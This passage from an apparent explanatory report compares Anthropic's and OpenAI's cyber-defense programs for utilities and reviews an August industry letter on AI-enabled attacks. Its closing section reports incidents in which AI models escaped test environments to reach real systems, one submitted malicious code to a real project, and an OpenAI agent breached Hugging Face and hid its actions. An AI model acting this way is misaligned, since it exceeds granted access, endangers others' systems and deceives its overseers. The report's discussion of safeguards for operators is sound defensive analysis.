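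OpenAI and Anthropic both sort defenders by the risk of their work. OpenAI's lower level, Daybreak Blue, offers its ordinary models for common defensive tasks. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive work, such as proving that an attack is possible. Anthropic has three tiers and includes Mythos in all of them. The companies also seem to differ on which customers they accept. OpenAI lists defense and law enforcement organizations among the 2,000 organizations and workspaces it has approved, whereas Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve defense or law enforcement organizations.

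Hitachi arranged its access in June through another OpenAI vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's September announcement doesn't mention that scheme or explain how it relates to Blue and Red, so an operator comparing suppliers would have to ask which scheme applies.

Johnson describes both companies' defensive programs as free, which is too broad. In September, OpenAI promised every verified government entity Daybreak Blue at half the normal commercial price, but those that want Red pay full price. In October, Anthropic offered government partners 40% off several products, so a public utility might well compare the two on price. Neither discount covers the cost of having someone check the results. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) made this objection to OpenAI's plan, adding that many utilities need more workers who understand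 the physical systems.

### The August warning letter

Both programs followed an open letter of August 27. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* said that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months and threaten targets including hospitals and water plants. More than 100 companies signed at first, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The Irish Times (2026) also lists Visa, Mastercard and CrowdStrike, which later became a founding partner of the CIDP.

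According to Axios, the signatories asked every organization to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and raise its standards for what it buys and builds, including AI-written code. They asked governments to share usable threat intelligence, coordinate defense from the local to the international level, and pay for some of it. The signatories made no specific commitments of their own and set no deadlines.

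They also asked the leading AI companies for several things, which the Cyber Mission meets unevenly:

- **Hands-on support.** The CIDP's on-site engineers are a direct answer to this request, at least for the partners.
- **The most capable models during major incidents.** Anthropic has helped states and large operators respond to incidents, and the partners get its frontier models. But Sabin and Johnson describe no emergency route for a utility under attack. The Defense tier of the Cyber Verification Program has a target of two days for a decision, which is a long time for a plant with falsified readings on its screens.
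- **Training.** Anthropic offers weekly training through its June program for state and local governments. The launch reports mention none for operators under the CIDP.
- **Significant funding.** Anthropic attached no reported sum to the Mission, so it falls short here, even though the company had given credits through earlier programs.

The Irish Times describes the request more broadly, as a call to give the best models to hospitals and infrastructure providers so that they can prepare. By that reading, the CIDP meets the request reasonably well for power, water and transport, because its partners mostly sell preparation. It doesn't cover hospitals, though some healthcare organizations got access through Project Glasswing instead.

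OSS Scanner doesn't match any of the requests to AI companies that Axios lists, but it serves the letter's general aim of fixing old weaknesses before attackers find them. It isn't clear how much the letter influenced Anthropic. The company launched the Mission six weeks after the letter, but it had been working with infrastructure companies since at least June, and neither Sabin nor Johnson links the Mission to the letter.

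### Trust after the summer's incidents

Anthropic offered to help protect vital systems a few months after security incidents involving its own models. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model got out of a test environment and accessed real systems, and described the changes it was making in response. In a separate July test, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access on and safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute reported no harm, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies had disclosed such incidents.

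Reporters said little about this in October. Sabin and Johnson don't mention the incidents. Sina Finance came closest, noting that malicious people and runaway AI agents had both been behind recent hacks, but it didn't name Anthropic's models. The Commission's reported plan became public eight weeks after the launch, so launch reports couldn't have included it.

OpenAI got a harder reception in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story, reported the $1 billion commitment alongside a July test in which an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide its actions. OpenAI had said in August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The story adds that similar concerns had emerged at Anthropic and that both companies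 were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives each a reason to want good news about security. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, likewise connected the August letter to models that had escaped their tests.

The incidents matter more for some parts of the Mission than for others. In OSS Scanner the model works offline, but it could still write a harmful patch, by mistake or otherwise. The UK test is a good reason for maintainers to read Claude's patches as carefully as they would a stranger's. A partner that gives Claude only a copy of a controller's code takes a similar risk.

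Attack tests on an operator's own network are more worrying. In these tests the model has tools, a goal and perhaps a connection to working equipment, much as it did when the models went wrong. A misconfigured boundary in a laboratory let Claude reach outside systems, and the same mistake at a plant could let it reach a running pump. Sabin and Johnson do not report any CIDP rule on whether Claude may connect to live control systems.

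Choosing OpenAI would not avoid the problem, and Anthropic's account of its failures does help an operator learn which safeguards failed. But disclosure after a failure doesn't protect a plant, so an operator could reasonably require its security firm to run Claude only on an isolated copy of the system and to let the plant's own staff read the logs.
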